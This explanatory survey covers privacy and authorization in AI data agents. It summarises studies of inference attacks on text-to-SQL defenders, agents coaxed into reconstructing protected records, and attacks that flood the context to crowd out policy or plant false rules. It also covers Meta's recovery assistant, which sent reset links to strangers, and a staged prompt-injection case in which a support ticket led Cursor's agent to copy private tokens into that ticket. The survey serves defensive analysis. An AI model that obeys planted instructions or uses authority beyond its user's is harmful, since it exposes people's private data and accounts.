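Differential privacy suits an agent that reports how many customers waited more than a week for a refund, but not one that has to pay one of them, because noise would make the amount wrong. This problem follows from the definition. Zhang considers a system that shows a record word for word. If the record is not in the database, the probability of showing it is zero, so the definition requires that the probability be at most δ when the record is there. With δ = 0.0001, that is at most once in 10,000 attempts on average, whatever the value of ε.

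An agent that handles both exact records and statistics needs ordinary access rules for the records and noise for the statistics. In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) built a system that can combine the two. A hospital researcher might ask in everyday language how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug. The system translates the question into a database query. It can release authorized data exactly and give only a noisy count for the rest. A language model also turns the hospital's written policy into database rules, which staff can check before anyone uses them.

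In its tests, the system leaked nothing when it had translated the policy correctly. The best models scored up to 89% on a measure of how well the translated rules matched the policy, so a hospital would need to check the translated rules. Sadia and colleagues also use the fact that different correct queries for the same question can need different amounts of noise. Their system found the query that needed the least noise in 75.3% of cases.

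Agents also make questions harder to count because they may retry after an error, split a task into many queries or continue the next day. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the total number of calls to private data beforehand and counts every retry. With four candidate prompts, eight attempts for each and ε = 0.025 per attempt, the total ε is at most 0.8. This calculated limit does not measure actual leakage. *AVEC* (2025) similarly caps what a personal agent reveals to a remote model, and the agent answers locally when it can to conserve its privacy budget.

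A privacy budget for each query is not enough, because the loss accumulates over the session. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe accounting across a session as an open problem and say that no established method combines a privacy budget with the access decisions and other protections an agent encounters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, also call for controls that track what an agent has released over a chain of queries. The budget also covers only the outputs that the designers included in their analysis, so if they left out error messages, an exact figure in one would not count against it.

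### When several accounts ask

A budget for each account fails if one person can open many accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write an answer. If each account has a budget of ε = 1 and the accounts search the same documents, ten accounts together can learn roughly as much as one account with ε = 3.16, and fifty can learn roughly as much as one with ε = 7.07.

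These figures grow with the square root of the number of accounts, more slowly than the simple sum. They apply to one type of noise, added independently to the search scores, and leave out anything the written answers reveal. Burnat proposes an audit that gives a guarantee up to a declared number of colluding accounts. The audit still requires an estimate of how many accounts work together, and accounts that deliberately behave differently remain a problem.

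*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) sets a stronger requirement, that the total privacy loss must not exceed the largest single budget when analysts with different budgets pool their results. This helps when the system knows the analysts and produces their results together. It does not by itself stop someone from opening new accounts and asking new questions.

Colluding accounts can average out the noise if each receives fresh noise. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a related case, where an agent sends a patient's medical values to an outside service that may try to recover them. With fresh noise for each request, the error in the recovered values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. The paper's method, RootGuard, adds noise to each value once and calculates all later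 answers from the noisy copy, so further requests didn't help the service. The method assumes that the agent has identified every private value correctly.

The same idea can work for a whole collection of documents. Zhang compares systems that use the budget on each answer, on each document, or once on an artificial copy of the collection. The table shows what ε = 10 means in each case. Where each document has its own budget, it assumes a document can be used once.

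| Where the system spends the budget | Total ε after 100 answers | If askers share answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each answer | Up to 1,000 | Their losses add up | The guarantee soon means nothing |
| On each document | At most 10 | No change | Popular documents become unavailable |
| Once, on an artificial copy | 10 | No change | Details missing from the copy are lost |

With a budget for each document, it doesn't matter who is asking, but useful documents can become unavailable quickly. If one query in a hundred draws on a document, the chance that it is still available falls to half after about 70 queries. If one query in four does, the chance falls to half in fewer than three. An agent that asks repeatedly about the same patients would soon have little left to read, and one busy or hostile user could use up documents that others need. An artificial copy of the documents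 allows unlimited questions, provided that the system never goes back to the originals. It is probably the most practical choice for agents that only study patterns.

The budgets in current research are also large. Three of the five systems in Zhang's comparison use ε of about 10 as their main setting, and Zhang found no justification for this from actual use. It seems to be where the systems start to give useful answers. Two of them held up well against attacks that try to detect whether a document is in the collection. The attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 without protection. But ε = 10 would allow a score of 0.99995, so these results are evidence only about the attacks and collections tested, and a better attack could score much higher without breaking the guarantee.

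## Language models that answer questions about private tables

An audit or a privacy budget applies a fixed calculation to every question. Many companies now put a language model between the asker and the database instead. In a task called text-to-SQL, the model translates a question from ordinary language into SQL, the standard database query language. Some systems also rely on the model to refuse questions that would expose private data.

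The model then has to determine whether the asker is allowed to read the data that a query uses. This is ordinary access control, which a database can enforce without the model. The model also has to determine whether the answer, combined with earlier answers, would let the asker deduce something they aren't allowed to read. The old audits used algebra for this, which works for totals but not for a fact that someone pieces together from a name, a receipt and an insurance claim.

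### The customer with the blood-pressure monitor

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies what happens when several agents each hold one table that is harmless on its own. In the paper's example, one agent can match customers' ID numbers to names, a second has a list of what each ID number bought, and a third has insurance claims that link products to health conditions. Someone questioning the agents finds that one customer bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, that his name is John, and that he has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that John is checking himself for heart trouble that no doctor has found.

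No table contains that conclusion, and a rule that protects diagnoses would not cover it, because John has no diagnosis. He may have bought the monitor for a relative, so the conclusion could be wrong, but an employer or insurer might still act on it.

Each agent knows what kind of data the others hold but can't see the contents. Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this type, in which an agent called Alice questions the others, the defenders, one at a time. Combining several tables leads to a sensitive conclusion in some scenarios and a harmless one in others, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. Alice ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The defenders ran on the same model, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or on OpenAI's GPT-5.

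### How well the defenders did

In the simplest defense, each defender reasoned step by step about the question and its own table before answering. In the second, the defender also tried to infer Alice's intent from her earlier questions. In the third, the defenders pooled the questions and answers so far and voted on whether to answer, and a single vote against was enough to refuse.

The first figure in each table cell is the share of sensitive scenarios that the defense blocked, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that Alice completed.

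| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Reasoning about intent | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Vote among defenders | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The results for step-by-step reasoning are worse than they look, because a scenario counts as blocked whenever Alice fails to reach the sensitive fact, even if the cause is Alice's own mistake. Against Qwen3-32B, Alice reached 68.9% of the sensitive conclusions and 68.9% of the harmless ones. The two rates also match for Gemini. These defenders apparently did not distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones, and most of the "blocked" cases may be tasks that Alice could not finish. Only GPT-5 gave real protection with this method.

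Reasoning about intent stopped most of the leaks, but with Qwen3-32B and Gemini it also reduced the success rate on harmless work by 12 to 13 percentage points. Voting blocked slightly fewer leaks and preserved more of the harmless work. In one scenario, Alice tries to find out who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Defenders that reasoned about intent refused her questions about payment, personal details and approval. The voting defenders released the payment records but refused the other two requests, so Alice got only part of the answer.

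Patil and colleagues also used a stricter measure, in which a defense gets credit only if it blocks a sensitive scenario and lets its harmless counterpart succeed. Gemini with the vote scored highest, at 61.8%, so it still got at least one scenario wrong in more than a third of pairs.

The better defenses also had information that a real system might not have. Their prompts specified which combination of data was sensitive, and that an asker could safely have part of it but not all. For GPT-5, that information may account for most of the improvement. Given the sensitive combination and the history of questions, but no instruction to think about intent, it blocked 92.1% of sensitive scenarios and allowed 64.0% of harmless tasks. Qwen3-32B blocked only 29.8% of sensitive scenarios with the same information, so the smaller model needed the extra reasoning about intent. To provide this information,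 a company would have to list its dangerous combinations in advance, and few people would think to include blood-pressure monitors.

The vote also requires the defenders to share what each has told the asker. This lets them see the whole pattern, which no single agent sees, but it gathers fragments that the company had kept apart. The experiment had only one asker, so it did not show whether an asker using several identities could defeat the vote, as one can defeat an audit.

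All the tables were synthetic, and Alice received a correct plan for each scenario. Patil and colleagues therefore treat the leakage as an approximate upper bound. Real attackers would often not know which agents to ask, or that the pieces could be combined. However, the bound applies only to planning. A stronger model than Qwen3-32B might carry out the same plan with fewer mistakes and extract more.

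### Several permitted queries to one database

The fragments can also come from a single database over a long conversation. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a school whose rules forbid anyone from seeing students' names together with their learning disabilities. Without using both protected columns in one query, a user could ask for the ID numbers of students with a disability and later for the names that match those numbers.

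Liu and colleagues tried to train small models to notice such sequences. They had a language model generate sequences of queries that together leak a protected fact, then made harmless versions by changing a query the attack depended on. They trained two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on both kinds. Before writing any SQL, each trained model reasons about the school's rules, the earlier questions and the new one, and decides whether to refuse.

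They also built a test called ShieldSQL, with 540 conversations and nine types of attack. It measures how often a model correctly judges whether the current question is safe. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was right 52.4% of the time, little better than chance. After training, it reached 84.6%, ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at 79.1% and DeepSeek-V3 at 79.4%.

GPT-4o's detection rate varied widely around its average, depending on the attack. It caught 92% of attacks that used complementary queries but only 50% of those that deduced a value from aggregates such as totals. The second type is closest to the attacks on statistical databases, where a fixed audit can check the arithmetic exactly, so such an audit may well work better than a language model for questions about sums.

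The 84.6% probably overstates the trained model's ability, because the process that generated its training examples also generated ShieldSQL, with manual corrections afterwards. On SecureSQL, an earlier test that some of the same researchers helped create, the trained Llama 3 had a much smaller lead, scoring 64.4% compared with 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 60.2% for GPT-4o. All three scores are low for a component meant to guard private data.

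Most of the methods also became less accurate as conversations grew longer, though the trained models declined less. This weakness matters because an attack by inference needs a series of questions. Liu and colleagues also calculated a reliability score that considers whether the SQL works and subtracts points for errors. Every system they scored this way on ShieldSQL scored below zero. The trained Llama 3 did best at −13.8, just ahead of GPT-4o-mini at −14.2.

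### Agents that plan the questions themselves

In 1979, a person using a tracker had to choose the groups and do the subtraction, but a data agent can do both. It receives a broad request, such as to find unusual sales in the last quarter, then decides which queries to run, combines the results and writes a report. Wang and colleagues tested whether attackers can use this ability to reconstruct protected records.

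Wang and colleagues tried two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker asks a series of permitted questions and combines the answers, for example by subtracting one total from another to find a single person's tax. In the other, the attacker states a general goal and the agent devises the queries itself. They ran 25 attacks of each type on DB-GPT, an open-source data agent, with four models. In May 2026 they ran the same attacks on two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, with the default access controls. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

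| System | Attacker asks each question | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |

Each cell has only 25 attempts, so 4% is a single success and small differences mean little. A clearer result is that three of the four models resisted the second version better than the first. A request that leaves the planning to the agent has to reveal something of its purpose, which perhaps makes it easier to recognize than separate questions.

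These figures may reflect excessive permissions as well as inference. Many data agents connect to the database through one shared account that can read more than the user is allowed to, and Wang and colleagues link both attacks to this second weakness. Running each query with the user's own permissions would fix this, but subtraction would still work for anyone allowed to see the totals.

Databricks blocked most attempts to make it break its rules, and often cited the relevant policy when it refused. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep policy instructions in the model's context throughout a session. They also tested an attack that first fills the session with harmless requests, so that the results crowd out the policy. On DB-GPT, the attack led to forbidden actions in 12% of attempts with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 28% with Gemini 3 Flash and 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded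 in 24% of attempts on BigQuery and none on Databricks. A limit that the database itself enforces does not weaken as the conversation grows.

A data agent can also do damage without revealing anything. If an attacker uploads a document with a false rule, such as an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5, the agent may follow it and give a colleague a wrong figure. Attacks using such documents produced a figure within 10% of the attacker's target in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% to 88% on BigQuery. Other requests sent agents into long, pointless searches. On Databricks, 76% to 80% of these requests used more than five times the normal resources. Databricks was the strongest system at preventing disclosure, so good protection against disclosure evidently does not ensure protection against these other harms.

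### Rules about reading, and what they leave out

Much of the research on text-to-SQL and privacy addresses the narrower question of whether a model follows rules about who may read which data. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds job roles to three existing sets of database questions. For instance, a sales analyst may read the sales table but not employees' departments, so the model should refuse if the analyst asks which departments sell the most per employee.

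Fei and colleagues counted a violation when a model wrote a query that the role did not permit, or any query at all when it should have refused. GPT-5 did so in 2.6% of cases on the easiest set and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.9% to 13.3%, though on the hardest set it also refused more permitted requests than GPT-5 did. A small Snowflake model specialized for SQL violated the rules in 48.7% to 82.0% of cases. In some of these cases, it correctly reasoned that it should refuse but wrote a query anyway.

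A violation in this test does not necessarily cause a leak, because the database can still reject the forbidden query. Fei and colleagues recommend keeping that check. They are mainly concerned about usefulness, because a model that keeps writing forbidden queries leaves its users with error messages when it might have found a permitted way to answer.

Hiding forbidden columns from the model was a poor substitute for teaching it to refuse. On one set of about 1,530 questions, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8% when it could see only the permitted columns. Exposure did shrink, as the number of forbidden queries that would have returned the right answer fell from 43 to about 30. But when the permitted columns were not enough to answer a question, the model often used them anyway and produced a wrong result instead of refusing.

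A second check helps with this kind of rule. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had one model write the SQL and another compare it with the user's permissions. They scored refusals from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and unnecessary ones. On the harder of their two sets, the separate check raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 0.55 to 0.82. Even with this check, a pair of GPT-4o-mini models fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

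*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) takes the decision to follow access rules away from the model. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. The paper's system, PCC-SQL, tracks which part of the query the model is writing and, wherever a column name belongs, removes the forbidden names from the choices. The rules can depend on how a query uses a column. For example, salaries might be "aggregate-only", so a query can average them but not list them. Other columns can be "condition-only", so a query can use them to select records but not display them.

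PCC-SQL produced no forbidden queries with any of three open models on any of three test sets. When Miyamoto and colleagues only told models the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 broke them in 20.4% of cases on one of the sets. PCC-SQL needs direct access to the model's choices, so it doesn't work with models that a company can reach only through an online service. It also covers only basic SQL. Permitted queries can still be wrong. On the same set where Claude was tested, the largest open model's queries matched the expected result for only 48.2% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

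The zero also doesn't measure what users can deduce from permitted results. Suppose the college with 12 employees makes salaries aggregate-only and leaves every other column public. A user can then ask for the average salary of female computer science professors, and because Dodd is the only one, the result is Dodd's salary. Making salaries condition-only has a similar flaw, because a user can test them against one figure after another. Miyamoto and colleagues describe inference over several queries and guarantees such as differential privacy as separate problems.

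Fei and colleagues also exclude inference, and give an example that involves no statistics. A role cannot read the salary column but can read hourly wages and hours worked, and multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the salary. An administrator could prevent this by blocking access to one of those two columns, but would first have to notice the connection, and payroll staff may need both.

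## Meta's account-recovery assistant, which sent reset links to strangers

In the spring of 2026, an AI support tool at Meta sent strangers links to reset other people's Instagram passwords. The confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, explains much of what happened.

### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" because he changed inessential details.

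Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. A customer who wanted debugging information could name a file for the compiler to write it to. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, and kept these statistics in a file called STAT in a directory called SYSX. So that the compiler could update STAT, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

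SYSX also contained Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler then tried to open BILL for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to BILL. It should have checked whether the customer did, because the customer had chosen the file.

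Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and finds a problem with each. It could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the code was older than that name, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

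The code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when Tymshare granted the license, which was meant only for the statistics. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the license, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between them. If the compiler then tried to open BILL on the customer's authority, the operating system would block it. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

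Hardy's preferred answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, which it would use to write statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A customer without access to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so the attack couldn't begin. The compiler wouldn't need to know file names or check permissions.

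A narrower permission would not have solved the problem. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy hints at this by noting that STAT needs protection too.

Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. He reports that such systems ran fast and were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, but the argument about the compiler does not depend on how well KeyKOS performed.

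This protection depends on the compiler using the right capability each time. Programmers can decide in advance which one a compiler uses, but an agent chooses as it works. If an agent holds a powerful capability of its own as well as the user's, an attacker may be able to get it to use the wrong one. Capabilities therefore protect an agent best when it holds only the authority supplied by the person making the request.

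### What Meta told the attorneys general

Meta had good reasons to make account recovery easier. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta* (2024) describes a letter asking the company to review how it protected users from account takeovers and lockouts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with making recovery faster and simpler. It reports a relative increase of more than 30% that year in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada.

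Meta launched its Meta AI support assistant in March (Meta, 2026). It could carry out certain requests on Facebook, including password resets, and Meta planned to extend this to Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

Meta gives its account of what went wrong in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. The letter concerns an "AI-assisted account recovery system" called High Touch Support. News outlets identified this system as the support assistant, though Meta doesn't use that name in the letter.

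Someone locked out of Instagram could ask High Touch Support to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, but because of a bug, it sent links even to addresses that had never been associated with the account. The recipient could then choose a new password.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery by Meta to 31 May. They list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June and addressed to users, also says the bug may have given strangers access between 17 April and 31 May. Over those 45 days, the average was about 450 accounts a day.

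Some reports conflict with these dates. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites the news site 404 Media, which found that the flaw had existed for several months, according to Telegram messages. Both could be right, since the flaw may have existed before any known abuse. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that attacks continued after Meta announced a fix.

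Meta calls its count an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, which reports 37 users in that state, Meta says it counted people whose password had been reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably accessed. Some of these logins may have come from the real owners. For instance, an owner who had changed email providers and asked for a link at the new address might look much like an attacker in Meta's records.

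The figure is an upper bound on takeovers but not on all the harm, because an intruder could read private messages that other people had written to the account's owner. Meta also warned users that the intruder might have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. It told the attorneys general that it did not know what personal information, if any, anyone had accessed.

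Krebs on Security (2026) reports that some hackers claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Others defaced the Obama White House's old account with pro-Iranian images.

### What two-factor authentication stopped

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta says that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security supports this account, reporting that the hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it enabled. Tangermann's early article had suggested that hackers completed the second step too.

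Two-factor authentication did not prevent the reset itself. A 10 June correction to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) clarifies that accounts with this protection were also targets of password resets. Meta's count leaves out these users, whose passwords a stranger may have changed without being able to get in.

Two-factor authentication worked because it did not depend on the support tool's decisions. The login system required a second factor whether or not the reset was legitimate. But this protected only the people who had turned it on, so it could not make up for the missing check on everyone else's accounts.

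### Whether the model was at fault

Meta told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path". Many others said the chatbot had been tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), from this week in security, quotes Meta's explanation but also says hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot.

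The public evidence fits a missing address check better than it fits attackers having to persuade the model. If persuasion had been necessary, some ways of asking should have worked better than others. Without a check, an ordinary request should have been enough, and the first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, describes a plain request. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for giving a support bot the power to complete an account takeover in one step.

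This evidence is limited because hackers publish only their successes, Meta has not released its logs, and its letter is a company lawyer's account of the company's own mistake. But Meta had little to gain from inventing a missing address check, which is embarrassing to admit.

Even if Meta's explanation is correct, "functioned as intended" understates the flaw in the design. The assistant could pass on an address that a stranger had typed, so the process was safe only if other code rejected that address. Meta could have found the problem before launch by requesting a reset link for a test account at an address not registered to it. It could also have counted the links sent to unregistered addresses and investigated if it found even one, since there should have been none by Meta's own description of how the system should have worked.

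Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* accepts that the assistant did what its designers built it to do, and sees this as the danger. It argues that companies have often left part of their security to the discretion of support staff without writing it into software, so nobody makes those judgments when an agent takes over the job. This may well be true of many companies, but it doesn't quite fit Meta's account, in which the software was supposed to make the check and failed.

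### Would a better model have helped?

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the model was too easy to persuade, Meta could train it to be more suspicious or have it pass doubtful cases to a person. If the address check was missing, Meta could repair the check and leave the model as it was.

A Stack Overflow article argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. It also describes a hypothetical human support worker who would notice a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email and refuse. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a good enough model might notice the same thing.

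What a model could have detected depends on the information it had, which Meta's letter does not explain. If it had access to the registered email address, even a fairly weak model could have compared that address with the new one. If it did not, an owner with a new email address and a stranger could have made exactly the same request. A better model might still have flagged the request for the White House account, but most of the 20,225 people were probably not famous.

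A better model would still leave some risk. If it had recognized 99% of the fraudulent requests, and each of the 20,225 accounts had faced one such request, about 200 accounts would still have been lost. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A working address check would have rejected every fraudulent request, however the attacker phrased it.

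The security company Quarkslab similarly treats confused deputies in general as an authorization problem that better prompts or smarter models will not fix. In its test, a stricter prompt stopped one attack but not another, and a permission check in the tool stopped the second attack. This shows why the check belongs in the tool, where its result does not depend on the model. The test used a small model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a current model would fail.

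### Whose authority should a reset use?

Stack Overflow recommends that the system check who is behind a session before it carries out a privileged action. This would be straightforward in Hardy's case, because the customer had logged in and the operating system knew what they were allowed to do. But someone locked out of Instagram hasn't logged in, and they are asking for help because they can't yet prove who they are in the usual way.

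Email recovery solves this by treating control of the registered mailbox as proof. Anyone may request a link, but only someone who can read that mailbox can use it. The link resembles one of Hardy's capabilities because it identifies one account and lets its holder set a new password. The system can safely create a link when a stranger requests one, as long as it sends the link to the owner.

A simpler design would let the assistant request a reset for a named account but not supply an address. The recovery system would look up the registered address and send the link there. A stranger could still annoy the owner with unwanted emails, but nothing the stranger typed could change where the link went.

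This would not help an owner who has lost access to the registered mailbox. They need another way to prove their identity, or a human who can approve an exception. 404 Media reports that people who had lost their accounts said they could not reach a human about the problem. A company under pressure to help such people will be tempted to accept a new address on weaker evidence, and attackers can then imitate the requests that were granted an exception.

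Secret isolation would have made no difference in this incident. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, key or token from the assistant, because the recovery system created a new credential, the reset link, and emailed it to the attacker. The assistant's request was enough to trigger that email, even if the assistant never saw the link. According to Meta, nobody had compromised the assistant, which passed on a kind of request that any user was allowed to make.

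### Repairs and aftermath

Meta says it disabled the tool the day it discovered the attacks and canceled all the reset links the faulty path had produced. It then blocked access to possibly affected accounts until their owners passed a security check, and told the owners to reset their passwords.

In the letter of 5 June, Meta promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. In the notice of 12 June, it told users that it had fixed the bug. That notice appears to be Meta's last detailed public statement on the incident. Meta does not seem to have announced a relaunch of High Touch Support since, and no regulator appears to have published findings. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page, offers help with regaining account access on Facebook and promises it "soon" for Instagram, but does not mention High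 Touch Support.

No lawsuit over the incident seems to have become public either. An earlier case suggests one difficulty such a suit could face. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026), a federal judge in California dismissed claims in January from Facebook users who said Meta was liable for failing to protect their hacked accounts. The judge found that they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company broke, but allowed them to file a new complaint. Instagram users could point to a specific check that Meta admits did not work, but they might still have to show that Meta had promised to perform that check.

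## The Supabase demonstration: private rows copied into a support ticket

The people who took over Instagram accounts made their requests to Meta's assistant themselves, but an attacker can also leave text where somebody else's agent will read it. In July 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, showed how a customer could use a support ticket this way to get a company's private data. The demonstration used Supabase, a service that hosts databases for app developers, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

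General Analysis staged the attack, and there is no public report of anyone stealing a Supabase customer's data this way. Some later accounts make this less clear. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) counts the case among "real-world incidents", and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* calls it a data leak. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), nobody had reported a customer losing data through the company's MCP server by September 2025. A theft could have gone unnoticed, since each step would have looked legitimate in the logs.

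### From the ticket to the private table

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company keeps its customer support tickets in the same database as a private table of access tokens for other services. An attacker signs up as a customer and files a ticket containing text addressed to the AI agent.

Later, a developer at the company asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets. The agent fetches them, reads the attacker's text and follows it as an instruction. It runs one query that reads the private table and another that adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker opens the ticket on the company's website and finds the tokens there.

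The developer's request was routine, and the attacker needed no access beyond what every customer has.

### Who could do what

Supabase databases can use row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. Pomerium sets out the rights of the three parties:

| | Support tickets | Private table of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Can create a ticket and exchange messages in it | No access |
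| Support worker | Can read and answer tickets | No access |
| Developer's agent | Full access | Full access |

The agent connected through a role called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security by design, so both of its queries were permitted. Everything the customer did was also permitted. The customer could write to a ticket and read it, and the agent could read the tokens and write to the same ticket. Together, these rights made the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, through which the customer could read a table that the database would have blocked them from reading directly.

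Supabase disputes the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. It says the rules remained fully enforced, but that the MCP server had higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the database still applied the rules to the customer and the support worker but had no rule that restricted the agent.

Gaire and colleagues suggest that monitoring could have caught the attack, because support work gives an agent no reason to read a table of tokens. Reading that table would be a good warning sign in an agent that only handles tickets. But this was a developer's coding agent, which might have good reasons to look at any table, so alerts would often be false alarms. Monitoring would also have to stop the second query, since the attacker could copy the tokens as soon as they appeared in the ticket.

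### Why hiding the agent's key would not have helped

Supabase's MCP server has a tool that runs SQL queries. The agent supplies only the query, and the server runs it with its own access and returns the rows. The attacker in the demonstration never asked for the agent's key.

A vault like the one Kenney and colleagues tested would have attached the right credential to both queries, because both went to the correct database.

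Supabase has since improved how it handles credentials. At the time of the demonstration, developers ran the MCP server on their own computers and created an access token by hand, which they could easily publish by accident with their code. In October 2025, Supabase introduced a version that it hosts itself, where developers log in through a browser (Supabase, 2025). This makes a token less likely to leak, but an agent with the same database rights could still run the same two queries.

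The product now also keeps some secrets away from the model. If a developer wants to store a new secret for their app's server code, the agent passes on only the secret's name, and the developer types the value into Supabase's website. On the same page, Supabase still uses a malicious support ticket as its example of prompt injection.

Secret isolation could have protected the tokens in the private table. If the company had kept them in a vault, the agent would have had none to copy. But the company couldn't move all the sensitive data out of the database, because the app needs customers' names, messages and orders to work.

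### The lethal trifecta

Three weeks before he wrote about the demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent's user:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker

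An agent with all three capabilities may follow an attacker's instruction to fetch the private data and send it out. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three.

The Supabase agent had all three: it could read the private table, it read untrusted content in the tickets, and it could write to a ticket that the attacker could see. Willison points out that most such attacks need the user to have connected several MCP servers, but Supabase's server could supply all three by itself, as GitHub's had in an earlier case.

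The outward route is the easiest of the three to overlook. The agent added a row to its own company's database, and the company's website showed that row to the customer. An allowlist of network destinations would not have stopped this, because the agent contacted only Supabase. The designers of a database tool can't know which tables a company's website will display, so they can't tell from a write command whether it will make data visible to customers.

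Willison says companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. That is harder for Supabase because many developers use the agent to change their databases.

The trifecta is a useful test because it doesn't require an estimate of how easily a model can be fooled, but it covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete records needs an agent that reads untrusted text and has write access, but the agent doesn't need to be able to send data out.

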